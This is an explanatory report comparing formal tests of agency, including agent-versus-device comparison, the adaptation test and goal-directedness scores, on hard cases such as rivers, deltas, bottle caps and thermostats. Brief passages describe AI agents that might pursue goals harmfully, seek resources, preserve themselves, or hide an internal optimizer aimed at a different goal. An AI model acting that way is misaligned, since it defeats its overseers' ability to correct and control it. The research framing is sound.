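# Thermostats, natural selection, markets and corporations as hard cases for formal tests of agency

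## The tests and the question put to them

An agent is a system that pursues goals. People are the standard example of an agent, and rocks of a non-agent. Well-informed people disagree about many other systems, including rivers, thermostats, steam engine governors, natural selection, markets and corporations. Philosophers have argued over some of these for decades. More recently, researchers, mostly in artificial intelligence and neighbouring fields, have proposed formal tests of agency, which are procedures for determining from a system's behaviour or causal structure whether, or how far, it is an agent.

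Physics alone does not distinguish agents from other things. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) points out that the same laws hold in a volume of space with a human in it and in one without, although the volumes with humans are usually far more dangerous. Following earlier work, he treats agents as things that act, perceive and pursue goals. His thesis formalises acting and perceiving and leaves goals for later. The tests below are about goals.

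A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heater on when the room gets colder than that and off when the room is warm enough. Does it want the room to be at 20 degrees? One person says yes, because anyone who assumes that it wants this, and that it can tell when the room is too cold, can predict when it will turn the heater on and off. Another says no, because a strip of metal bends and touches a contact, and the word "wants" adds nothing to that explanation. The two could agree about every part of the thermostat and still disagree about whether it wants anything.

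### Dennett's stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett turned the dispute into a question about prediction. Someone who takes the *physical stance* towards a system predicts its behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that it will do what it was designed to do. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. In *Dennett's Ark*, a review for the London Review of Books, Philip Johnson-Laird matched the physical stance with the weather, the design stance with a computer, and the intentional stance with an organism or, occasionally, a thermostat.

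Dennett's 1981 essay *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief that bear on what such a successful prediction proves. For a realist, having a belief is like carrying a virus, in that it is a fact about what is inside a person, and observers can guess at it more or less well. For an interpretationist, it is more like having style or talent. Dennett wanted to keep something of both views. He held that how well the intentional stance predicts a system is an objective matter, and that a believer is just a system that the stance predicts reliably and in depth.

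That seems to support the person who answered yes about the thermostat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* replies with a "unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways, using many different sensory cues, and no single chemical or physiological explanation covers all of those episodes without also covering behaviour unrelated to food. The explanation "it wants food" does. A thermostat has one sensor and one switch, so a single mechanical explanation already covers everything it does, and saying that it wants something does not unify its behaviour any further.

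Four of the five tests below take Dennett as their point of departure, and they differ in which part of his idea they keep.

### The agent-or-device test

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the comparison of stances into a calculation. It sets aside the design stance and compares the physical and intentional stances as explanations of a system's recorded behaviour. The record contains the input $x_t$ that the system receives and the output $y_t$ that it returns at each time step $t$. To make this record, someone must first decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin.

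A mechanical explanation is a *device*: a rule that gives the probability of the next output from the history so far, with no mention of what the output is for. Nobody knows in advance which rule to try, so Orseau and colleagues use a weighted mixture of many. If the rule $d$ has prior weight $w_d$, the mixture gives the observed outputs the probability

$$M_d(y\mid x)=\sum_d w_d\,d(y\mid x).$$

An explanation by purpose starts from a goal $u$, a function that scores how things turn out. From the goal and a model of the environment one can compute the best action at each step. The agent hypothesis is that the system takes a best action most of the time and slips with some probability $\epsilon$. A weighted mixture over goals then gives the observed outputs a probability $M_g(y\mid x)$. Orseau and colleagues give each mixture a prior probability of one half, and Bayes' rule yields

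$$P(\text{agent}\mid y,x)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_d(y\mid x)+M_g(y\mid x)}.$$

A value near 1 means that, for an observer with these priors, some goal explains the record much better than the rules do. The comparison automatically penalises flexibility, because a family of rules that could fit almost any behaviour spreads its probability over many possible behaviours and assigns little to the one that occurred.

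Orseau and colleagues tried this by steering a triangle through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices they allowed were rules that respond only to the kind of cell in front of the triangle and to its last move, about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules in all. The agents they allowed had one of four goals, one for each balloon. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent mixture by roughly 940 to 1. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, where 36 would have done, it was still classed as an agent, because a reactive rule does not easily get there at all. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device mixture by more than 200 million to 1. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was also classed as a device, though an onlooker might well have said that it wanted to avoid walls. On 100 random moves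 the result was 0.92 for "device", which means very little because both explanations were bad and the device one was only slightly less bad.

The result depends on the priors, which are hard to choose in the general case. A natural choice is to weight each rule by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, which favours simpler rules. But one of those programs is a planner that reads in a goal and computes the best action. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device, with a description longer by only the fixed length of the planner, so the odds in favour of "agent" can never rise above a fixed limit, however long one watches. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalises rules for computing time. This removes the limit, but the agent hypothesis is not penalised for the time its planning takes, so everything may come out as an agent.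 They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They openly accept that the result depends on the observer, and subtitle their paper "A Relative Definition of Agency".

### The adaptation test

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) raise two objections to Orseau and colleagues' test. The first is that a test based only on behaviour might credit a rock with the goal of blocking a pipe because it happens to be exactly the right size to do so. The second is that when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is already so short to describe that a goal cannot shorten the description. They instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy (the rule that maps what it observes to what it does) if its actions affected the world differently. The rock does not meet this definition because it would stay the same if the pipe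 were wider.

The tests use causal models to make "if things were otherwise" exact. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing its needle down with a finger does not cause one. The push is an *intervention*, which means setting a variable from outside, in place of whatever normally sets it. A causal diagram has an arrow from one variable to another if setting the first to different values changes the second while everything else is held fixed. Experiments that intervene in this way can settle where the arrows go, which observation alone often cannot do.

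Kenton and colleagues then pair each *object-level variable*, which is an event in a single run, with a *mechanism variable*, written with a tilde, that fixes how the event depends on its causes. An object-level intervention changes an event in one run, and the system has no chance to prepare for it. A *mechanism intervention* is a lasting change in how one variable depends on others. The system has the chance to adjust to it, for example by learning over many runs while the change stays in force.

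In the worked example, a mouse in the middle of three squares decides whether to go left or right ($D$). The squares are icy, so its position afterwards ($X$) matches its decision with probability $p=0.75$, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q=0.9$ and in the left-hand one otherwise. The mouse's utility ($U$) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise. Going right succeeds with probability $0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.7$ and going left with probability 0.3, so a mouse that knows these probabilities goes right.

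If the cheese is permanently moved so that $q=0.1$, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this goes left. Its policy $\tilde D$ has responded to the mechanism $\tilde U$, so the diagram gains an arrow $\tilde U\to\tilde D$. If instead the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up opposite to where it aimed ($p=0.25$), the mouse again does better to aim left, so there is also an arrow $\tilde X\to\tilde D$. Both arrows run against the order of events, because the mechanisms behind later events shape the rule for what the mouse does earlier.

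An arrow between mechanisms is not yet enough. Kenton and colleagues want to know which variable the decision is *for*, and whether the policy responds for the sake of its effects or through some plain physical linkage. An arrow $\tilde W\to\tilde V$ is a *terminal edge* if it meets two conditions:

1. $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ after the experimenter has cut $W$ off from everything downstream of it.
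2. $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ once the experimenter has cut $V$ off from everything downstream of it.

The arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ meets both conditions. Nothing lies downstream of the cheese, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse still adapts when the cheese moves. If a conveyor belt carried the mouse to a square regardless of its decision, and the mouse knew this, it would have no reason to change its policy when the cheese moved. The arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$ fails the first condition. If the cheese were handed out regardless of where the mouse ended up, the mouse would stop responding to how slippery the ice is, because its position matters to it only as a way to get cheese. So the test labels $D$ a decision and $U$ the utility that the decision serves, and it finds an agent if there is at least one such pair. In a chain where $X$ causes $Y$ and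 $Y$ causes $Z$, and no mechanism responds to any other, the test finds no agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the right diagram under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent responds optimally to every mechanism intervention. Without those assumptions, it may produce false positives. The result also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the diagram left out the cheese, the procedure would label the mouse's position as its utility. Someone also has to decide whether the system includes its *creation process*, meaning the design, training or selection that gave it its policy. A policy that never changes after its designer finishes it will fail the test by itself, but the policy and designer may pass if they are treated as one system.

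### The goal-directedness score (MEG)

The adaptation test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, returns to prediction and proposes a numerical measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better than chance a utility function predicts a system's decisions.

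Their mouse has no ice. The cheese lies to the left or the right with equal probability, the mouse can see which, and it moves towards the cheese or away from it. The hypothesis is that the mouse values cheese, with utility $+1$ for getting it and $-1$ for not getting it. This does not yet predict anything definite, because a mouse could pursue cheese with any degree of competence. For each level of success that a mouse could reach, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible, so that the prediction contains nothing except the goal and the level of competence. Write $\Pi_U$ for the set of these model policies and $\pi$ for what the mouse in fact does. The score is

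$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

The sum runs over the system's decisions $D$. $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ stands for what the system observes before the decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ for the number of options it has. The term in brackets is the log-probability the model policy assigned to the actual decision, minus the log-probability under blind guessing. Taking the maximum selects the level of competence that predicts the decisions best.

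For a mouse that approaches the cheese 80% of the time, the best model policy also approaches it 80% of the time. Its average log-probability, with natural logarithms, is $0.8\ln0.8+0.2\ln0.2\approx-0.50$. A uniform guess between two options scores $\ln\tfrac12\approx-0.69$. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable from the goal and scores $0-(-0.69)=0.69$, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system with respect to a utility that its decisions cannot affect. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the negated utility function predicts it just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a change of sign could mark such cases as negative, but they omit it for simplicity.

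The upper limit of MEG grows with the number of decisions and options, so MEG behaves like an amount of evidence. MacDermott and colleagues computed the score of optimal policies on a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top while they made the goal easier to reach. The score was 37.8 with one goal square and 18.9 with four, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence of trying. If the utility function is unknown, one can search over a class of utility functions and take the highest score. In the same experiment, that version stayed between 32 and 36, because the optimal policies kept heading for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal still predicted them well.

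MacDermott and colleagues list advantages of MEG over the adaptation test, one of which points to a real problem with that test. *Discovering Agents* doesn't settle what makes a variable a mechanism. The adaptation test finds an agent in a causal model of the cheese-seeking mouse drawn with mechanism variables, but not in essentially the same model drawn without them. MEG is the same for both. MEG has a corresponding weakness, which MacDermott and colleagues also acknowledge. It measures prediction only in the circumstances the system meets, so two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if an early difference leads them into different surroundings. They suggest computing MEG under interventions as a remedy and leave that for future work.

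### The convergence test

The convergence test comes from *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020), which defines an *optimizing system* as a physical process in which some part of the world moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations, from any starting point in a much broader range, the *basin of attraction*, despite disturbances on the way. To apply the test, one looks at how the system's state changes over time, checking first for a set of end states that is small compared with the basin and then for recovery after a push. The test requires neither an observer who chooses a stance nor a list of candidate goals.

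A computer that calculates the square root of 2 by the following procedure is an optimizing system, and it illustrates all three parts. It starts with any positive number $x$ and repeatedly replaces it with the average of $x$ and $2/x$. From 1, the sequence runs 1.5, 1.417, 1.4142. If someone then changes the number to 5, the sequence runs 2.7, 1.72, 1.44, 1.4145, approaching the square root of 2 again. The positive numbers are the basin, the square root of 2 is the target, and the change to 5 is the disturbance.

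Flint treats the engine of optimization and the thing it works on as one system and does not look for an agent inside it. Kenton and colleagues object that this leaves open which part is the agent and which is its environment. The definition also sets no threshold for how small the target must be. *Defining optimization* adds the concern that most definitions of optimization may be too broad. If a system has an attractor (a state or set of states it settles into), these definitions, applied as they stand, count any path that starts in the attractor's basin as optimization. Even very simple systems can have attractors, while most people are interested in optimization because it is unusual or impressive.

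### The belief interpretation

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume a full description of a system's internal workings as a machine with inputs, internal states and outputs. They look for a way to interpret each internal state as a belief, meaning a set of probabilities over hidden causes of the inputs. The interpretation is consistent if, after each input, the machine enters a state that stands for the belief Bayes' rule prescribes, given its previous belief and that input. A machine with a consistent interpretation is a reasoner. To make it an agent, Biehl and Virgo add a goal and require every output to be the best action for that goal given the current belief. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard mathematical form of such a problem, in which the decision-maker sees only clues to the true state of things and collects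 rewards over time. In their example, the internal state is a single number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that one of two hidden states holds, and the machine switches from one action to the other when the number passes 0.1188. A machine with a wrong model of its surroundings can still have a consistent interpretation, and Dennett's criterion, how well the interpretation predicts behaviour, is not part of the test.

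### Goals that come too cheaply

An old objection to any proposal of this kind is that every sequence of choices maximises some utility function, if only the one that rewards making exactly those choices. If that were enough for agency, everything would be an agent. The tests avoid this result in different ways, which largely explains why they disagree about cases later in the report.

Orseau and colleagues rely on weights. A goal tailored to one record of behaviour is either absent from their list or so complicated that it starts with almost no probability. MacDermott and colleagues rely on the choice of variables, measuring goal-directedness towards something other than the system's own actions, such as where the mouse ends up. They warn that with a broad enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to the actions themselves, so they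 see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs. Kenton and colleagues rely on experiment, since a goal invented after the fact would not make a policy change when the world changes.

The belief interpretation does the least to exclude trivial cases. Every deterministic machine can be consistently interpreted as an agent, using a short construction that goes beyond what Biehl and Virgo wrote. Let the hidden cause be an exact copy of the machine's internal state, treat the machine as certain of it, and reward whatever the machine does in that state. Bayes' rule then holds trivially and every action is optimal. Biehl and Virgo can accept this result because they apply the word "agent" to the *pair* of a machine and an interpretation, and they can admit that some pairs are trivial. But the existence of an interpretation is then little evidence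 by itself, and a more useful test would look for an interpretation that does not just copy the machine.

### Why the contested systems are the useful ones

The tests of agency give the same answers about people and rocks, apart from the trivial interpretation just described, which a rock can have too. These cases therefore don't show which feature of a person each test detects. Similarly, a colour test and a weight test for gold give the same answers about a wedding ring and a cork, but different answers about pyrite, which has roughly the colour of gold but is much lighter. A hungry person reaches the kitchen from any room in the house, walks round a chair in the way, and goes to the garage instead if she hears that the food is there. "She wants lunch" predicts this better than any list of reflexes. A rock in a field does one thing, has no options to score, stays wherever someone kicks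 it and adjusts to nothing.

They give different verdicts when a system has only some of those features. AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, contains a network that chooses a move directly from the position on the board, without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues use it as an example of a purely reactive system that strongly invites the intentional stance, because a mechanical description would be an enormous list of weights, while "it wants to win" is a few words. Kenton and colleagues hold that a trained policy is generally not an agent once training has ended, because it will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects. By that reasoning, the network would not count as an agent, since it would keep playing for more territory even if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won. The verdicts conflict because the first depends on what the network does in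 the world as it is, and the second on what it would do if the world changed.

The results matter because agency is treated as a reason to expect danger in arguments about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Kenton and colleagues want a test partly because a competent agent may pursue its goal in harmful ways in conditions that its designers did not foresee, and may seek resources and try to preserve itself as means to that goal. If a test counts systems as agents even when they lack the properties this reasoning depends on, a positive result is not evidence of danger.

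## Rivers and falling stones

Almost nobody calls a falling stone an agent. Saying that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground fits the fact that it always lands. But according to Orseau and colleagues, who take the example from Dennett, this does not explain why the stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly.

Orseau and colleagues leave the example there, but their formula can put a number on the difference. Suppose an observer records a sideways throw as 100 moves on a grid, each of them up, down, left or right, and that 60 are down and 40 are sideways. If the stone's goal is the ground, the best move is always down, so the agent hypothesis has to treat the 40 sideways moves as slips. Averaging over all rates of slipping, it gives the record the probability

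$$\frac{1}{3^{40}}\cdot\frac{1}{101\binom{100}{40}}\approx 2^{-163.5}.$$

The first factor is the penalty for guessing which of three wrong moves each slip was, and the second is the penalty for guessing when the slips came. Newton's laws predict every move, so the mechanical explanation incurs neither penalty. With the $2^{-\ell}$ prior, it is more probable here even when its description is 160 bits longer.

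A better goal to attribute to the stone is minimizing action, which is kinetic minus potential energy added up over the flight. By the principle of least action, the stone takes the path with the smallest action of all those between two given points in a given time. Physicists can derive the parabola from this principle, which fits the path exactly. But the calculation requires knowing where and when the stone lands, which is what an observer would want to predict. Newton's laws predict the landing from the throw alone.

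### Water on a slope

The comparison is much closer for running water. On a grid of heights, "move to the lowest neighbouring square" is a mechanical rule, and "get as low as possible at each step" is a goal. They are about equally long and predict the same moves, so the agent-or-device test gives a result near one half. A longer-range goal, such as reaching the sea, predicts the water's path less well. A planner with that goal would make a short climb out of a hollow if it led to the sea, whereas water stays in the hollow and forms a lake.

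The goal-directedness score does not compare a goal-based explanation with a mechanical one, and water gets the maximum score. Suppose a drop has four neighbouring squares at different heights, its decision is which one to move to, and its utility is how far it descends. If it always takes the steepest way down, its movement is perfectly predictable from that utility. It scores $\ln 4\approx1.39$, the maximum for one choice among four and twice the score of the mouse that always finds the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues did not propose this application, and they could reply that water makes no decisions. But their formula takes the list of decisions as given, so that reply would need a separate justification.

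The convergence test also lets water in. *The ground of optimization* counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, because the ball can start anywhere in the valley, ends at the bottom, and still ends there if someone knocks it on the way. A stone above a plain passes by the same reasoning, at least as far as its height goes. Billiard balls fail, since moving one of them while they are rolling changes where they come to rest. A satellite fails too, because after a nudge it stays in its new orbit. (The essay later gives a satellite as an example of a system that settles into a stable loop, which is hard to square with this.)

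Flint does not discuss rivers, but a river is similar to the ball in the valley. Its basin of attraction is its drainage basin, the area from which rain runs to the river's mouth. The water flows around boulders, and if a landslide blocks it, it pools until it spills over, which a ball could not do. The sun has to keep lifting the water back up, but Flint suggests assuming an outside power source for systems that need one.

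He would also say that optimization comes in degrees. Suppose a robot in the valley has the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the robot can lift the ball over it, so the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance than the ball alone. That system is also *retargetable*, meaning that a microscopic change can give it a different target. Flipping one sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point instead, while no change that small will make the ball alone roll somewhere else. Rivers are in between. No microscopic change will redirect a river, but water pouring through a small cut in a levee can widen the cut until the whole river leaves by a new route.

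The ball is still not an agent, and Flint never claimed it was. When a commenter, Chantiel, raised the case of water evaporating from a bottle cap, Flint replied that a container built to evaporate water and condense it in one central place would be an optimizing system. He compared it to a ball rolling down a hill, which is also an optimizing system and has "nothing resembling agency".

A review posted under *The ground of optimization* argues that learning is missing from the account. An agent can steer any of a whole class of worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without this condition, the reviewer warns, bacteria "optimizing" for infection end up in the same category of risk as AI. This seems right as far as it goes, but water comes close to meeting the condition. It reaches low ground on almost any terrain without a map, and it even does so better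 with repetition, because each flood deepens the channel for the next.

### Where the system ends

The ball differs from the satellite because friction stops it. Without friction, it would roll back and forth across the valley forever. As the ball slows, the information about where it started passes into heat, the tiny motions of the air and the ground.

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, bases a general account on losses of this kind. A goal-directed system takes many starting states to few final ones, so its entropy, here the uncertainty about its exact state, falls. But the laws of physics are reversible, so the information about the starting state cannot vanish and must have gone somewhere the observer is not tracking. Conversely, whenever the entropy of some part of the world falls, an observer can call the final states that part's goal.

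Her example is Maxwell's demon. A gas fills two chambers with a small door between them, and a demon opens the door only for molecules going left. Eventually all the gas is on the left, wherever each molecule began, and one can accurately say that the gas "wants" to shrink. With a thousand molecules, a thousand bits of uncertainty about which side each was on have moved from the gas into the demon's memory, which now records where the molecules came from. If the observer counts the demon as part of the system, the entropy stays constant and there is no goal. Whether the system is goal-directed therefore depends on where the observer draws its boundary.

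This raises a difficulty for the convergence test, which Flint applies to closed systems. A closed system described in full detail never narrows to fewer states. The ball in the valley passes only because the description includes the ball's position and leaves out the heat. The same is true of Flint's example of a team building a house, so the difficulty doesn't count against rivers in particular.

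According to Samengo, observers in practice ascribe purpose only where they cannot see the source of order or would find it too hard to represent. If the demon works only on weekdays, "the gas wants to shrink" predicts badly, and the observer needs a better model. In a river the source of order is gravity acting on a slope, which is visible and easy to represent. That explains why people don't ascribe purposes to rivers, but it does so by comparing explanations, as the agent-or-device test does, without using the entropy.

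### The bottle cap

Under another common definition, a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. Filan objects in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* that the lid of a water bottle meets this definition. Without the lid the water would spill or evaporate, so the lid would count as optimizing for water in the bottle, even though it is just a rigid object that somebody designed. A riverbed would also qualify, since without it the water would spread out and soak away.

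Filan concedes that the lid is not a very strong counterexample, because one can exclude anything that is simpler to describe as a rigid object than as an optimizer. His second example is his liver, which is hard to describe. It would be wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance. Yet if it stopped working, he would die and earn nothing, and given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything the liver could do that would raise the balance further.

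Filan asked because someone who trains a program to score well might unknowingly produce one that runs its own optimizer, aimed at a slightly different goal. He wanted a definition that people could check against the source code before running the program. The intentional stance doesn't help with this, because anyone who has the code can work out the behaviour mechanically.

The replies to his post try several repairs:

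- One commenter pointed out that lids and livers are both products of optimizers, and suggested a definition of being "downstream from an optimizer". Filan answered that, as worded, it would put the earth's crust downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. The commenter then required the system to come causally after the optimizer, and proposed calling the liver a health optimizer because its effect on the bank balance runs through health.
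- Another imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, determined to stay on the bottle. It would succeed in a far wider range of circumstances than an ordinary cap, including hostile ones. This is close to Flint's idea of robustness.
- A third required sensing, at least two options for acting, and a connection between them that tends to raise some score. The lid senses nothing and can do only one thing. The liver senses blood but not bank accounts. Bubbles in boiling water are unclear, since they qualify if one says that they have the "option" of moving another way.
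- A fourth held that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't know how a thing works. Bubbles are born, grow, split and die, and nobody pities them because everybody knows that they are steam. Filan replied that he fully understands a standard algorithm for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, and it still seems to him to be optimizing.

The third proposal is the most useful for rivers because it isolates the disputed question of whether the water had other options. Water received the maximum goal-directedness score only after someone had decided to count the other three squares as options.

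*The ground of optimization* excludes the lid for a different reason. The water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule that gets out does not come back. Flint thinks the question about the liver has no answer, because the person and the economy together are an optimizing system, and asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

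The definition also misses some optimizers. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* constructs such cases using a device from the philosophy of responsibility. For instance, suppose a second robot stands ready to bring the ball down if the first one fails. The first robot then makes no difference to where the ball ends up, though it is plainly working to get it there. In a later review of his bottle cap post, Filan wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet produced the definition he wanted.

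### Do rivers minimise something?

A stronger case for treating rivers as goal-directed comes from hydrology. River networks all over the world branch in similar, tree-like patterns. In the 1990s Ignacio Rodriguez-Iturbe, Andrea Rinaldo and colleagues explained this with the theory of *optimal channel networks*, according to which water drains through a network that dissipates as little energy as possible.

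The energy that water loses in a stretch of channel is proportional to its flow $Q$ times the height it drops, and the drop is the slope times the length $L$. As *Generation and application of river network analogues for use in ecology* explains, slopes are gentler where more water flows, roughly in proportion to $Q^{\gamma-1}$. Multiplying these together gives the total for the network, in the form that *Emergent spectral properties of river network topology* uses:

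$$E=\sum_i L_i\,Q_i^{\gamma},\qquad 0<\gamma<1.$$

A usual value for $\gamma$ is one half, so each stretch costs its length times the square root of its flow.

If two streams, each with one unit of flow, run to the sea in separate channels of length 10, the cost is $10+10=20$. If each instead runs for 3 and they then share a channel of length 8, the cost with $\gamma=1/2$ is $3+3+8\sqrt2\approx17.3$. Each stream now travels 11 instead of 10, but the shared channel carries twice the water at 1.41 times the cost per unit of length. With $\gamma=1$, doubling the flow would double the cost, so the shared route would cost 22, more than the separate channels. The two routes cost the same when $\gamma$ is about 0.81. *Variational Analysis of Landscape Elevation and Drainage Networks* (2019) finds the same pattern for whole landscapes: when $\gamma$ is above 1, every stream takes the shortest path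 to the edge; between 0 and 1, trees form that look like rivers; and below 0, the best networks contain loops.

*Generation and application of river network analogues for use in ecology* says that comparisons with river networks around the world support the theory well, but this is true only if "minimum" means a local minimum, a network that no small change would improve. *An Analytical and Numerical Study of Optimal Channel Networks* worked out the statistics of the best possible network, such as how quickly catchments become rarer as they get larger, and these differ from the statistics of real rivers. Adjusting $\gamma$ does not remove the mismatch, because according to *Local minimal energy landscapes in river networks* the best possible network has the same statistics for every value from one half up to 1. Local minima do match the river data. A river stays in the first local minimum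 it reaches, because only exceptional events change its course radically. *Explaining the climate sensitivity of junction geometry in global river networks* likewise describes real networks as rarely perfect, and limited to what they can reach by shifting sideways or capturing a neighbour's water.

It is also unclear whether the minimising explains anything. *Cellular Models for River Networks* simulates erosion without assuming that any quantity is minimised. In a sample run, the energy sum still fell from 7,600 to between 6,700 and 6,800, then almost levelled off. *The Tao of the River*, from the University of Kentucky, describes how this could happen. Concentrated water flows more efficiently than a thin sheet, so water tends to gather into channels. It erodes the channels it uses, which makes them more likely to carry water next time. Other theories of branching do not start from a minimum.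 Żukowski, Morawiecki and colleagues (2022), in *Through history to growth dynamics*, treat river networks as the result of unstable growth at the tips of channels, and reconstruct the rules of growth by running a finished network's growth backwards.

The regularities in river networks are not in doubt, but they are weak evidence of a goal. *Climate’s influence on topography encoded in stream network topology and geometry* examined 16,322 stream networks in the United States and found that about 73% of them repeat the same branching pattern at different scales. The claim that a network minimises energy leads to false predictions if it means the lowest energy of any possible network, and it adds little to a description of erosion if it means a local minimum. The network would still pass the less demanding convergence test, with all the local minima as its target, just as Flint admits a tree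 that could grow into any of many full-sized shapes.

### The adaptation test, today and over centuries

Kenton and colleagues do not apply their test to rivers, but it could be applied to a fork where water divides between a left and a right channel, with the share that goes left treated as the possible decision. Over a single day, gravity and the shape of the bed fix how the water divides. If a lasting change downstream made the left channel end in a salt flat instead of the sea, the water at the fork would divide exactly as before, and the test would find no agent. A dam across the left channel would eventually back the water up to the fork and send it right, but it would do this by changing the water level there, without changing the rule for how water divides at each level. A modeller who left out the water level would see the rule itself change, and might find an agent.

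Over centuries the water reshapes the bed, which changes the rule too. Suppose the land at the far end of the left channel sinks. The channel becomes steeper, its water cuts faster, and the cutting works its way upstream until it deepens the left side of the fork, which then takes more water. This resembles the mouse changing direction when the cheese moves. Now suppose that pumps hold the flow in the left channel constant, whatever happens at the fork. The cutting still works its way upstream and the fork still changes, unlike the mouse on the conveyor belt. The fork therefore fails the second condition for a terminal edge, and the test correctly treats it as a plain physical linkage.

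A delta is harder to exclude. Rivers drop silt near the sea, and when one channel clogs, the river breaks out into another. In a simplified delta with two channels, let $D$ be the channel the river occupies in a given year and $U$ be whether that channel stays open. Suppose the left channel takes 100 years on average to clog and the right one 300, and each clears while out of use. The river then spends a quarter of its time in the left channel. If someone permanently swaps the two clogging rates, it spends three quarters of its time there. The policy $\tilde D$, the share of time in each channel, has therefore responded to $\tilde U$.

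Nothing in this model lies downstream of $U$, so the arrow meets the first condition. If clogging is made independent of where the river is, with the same rate in both channels, the river divides its time equally between them whether that rate is once in 50 years or once in 500. The policy no longer responds to the rate, so the second condition also holds. The edge is therefore terminal, and the test classifies the delta as an agent whose goal is an open channel.

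Most people would call the delta a false positive. Kenton and colleagues give a proof that excludes false positives, but one of its five assumptions, Assumption 4, is that only decisions have incoming terminal edges. If the first condition has drawn an edge into a variable that is not a decision, the proof concludes "by Assumption 4" that the second condition will remove it. The proof includes no separate argument that physical feedback must fail the second condition, which is the point in question for the delta. The theorem therefore can't settle whether the delta makes decisions. Someone who accepts Assumption 4 has to conclude that it does, while someone who is sure that it doesn't has to conclude that the assumption is false here, in which case the guarantee does not apply.

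Kenton and colleagues present Assumption 4 as a weak form of the familiar principle that causal mechanisms do not depend on one another. Their example is the way temperature depends on altitude, which is the same in every country. The assumption is reasonable for laws of nature, but a riverbed is a mechanism that the river can rebuild. One could also accept the verdict and call the delta a very simple agent. An animal that stays where there is food and wanders off when the food runs out meets the same two conditions in the same way. To count the animal as an agent but not the delta, one needs a further difference between them, which the adaptation test does not supply.

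## Thermostats

A simple room thermostat contains a strip of two metals bonded together, such as brass and steel. Brass expands more than steel as it warms, so the strip bends when the temperature changes. When the room gets cold enough, the strip touches a contact and completes a circuit that starts the heater. When the room warms up, the strip bends away and the heater stops. Turning the dial moves the contact closer to the strip or further from it, which changes the temperature at which they touch.

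Thermostats start and stop the heater at different temperatures, because with a single switching temperature it would turn on and off every few seconds. A thermostat set to 20 degrees might start the heater at 19 and stop it at 21. At 20 degrees the heater may be on or off, depending on which of those two temperatures the room last reached, so the thermostat has to store one bit of history. In many models a small magnet does this by holding the contact shut.

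Unlike the bottle cap, a thermostat senses something, has two options, and connects what it senses to those options in a way that tends to produce a particular result. Unlike the river, it could easily have had the opposite connection, since a strip mounted the other way round would start the heater in a warm room and stop it in a cold one.

### Purpose as feedback

Cornelis Drebbel was building furnaces that kept a set temperature by the 1620s, but the claim that such a machine has a purpose in a scientifically useful sense came much later. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, called behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. They admitted that this was vague and explained it with examples. A clock's designer has a purpose, but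 the clock's movement is not directed towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo has the purpose built in.

Rosenblueth and colleagues argued that all purposeful behaviour needs *negative feedback* at some point, in which the remaining distance from the goal (the error) controls the output and keeps it from overshooting. Positive feedback, as in an amplifier that returns part of its output to its input, adds to the signal instead of correcting it. They thought that purpose had fallen into disrepute because people took it to mean a cause that comes later than its effect. Feedback requires no such cause, and a machine that has it can be completely deterministic.

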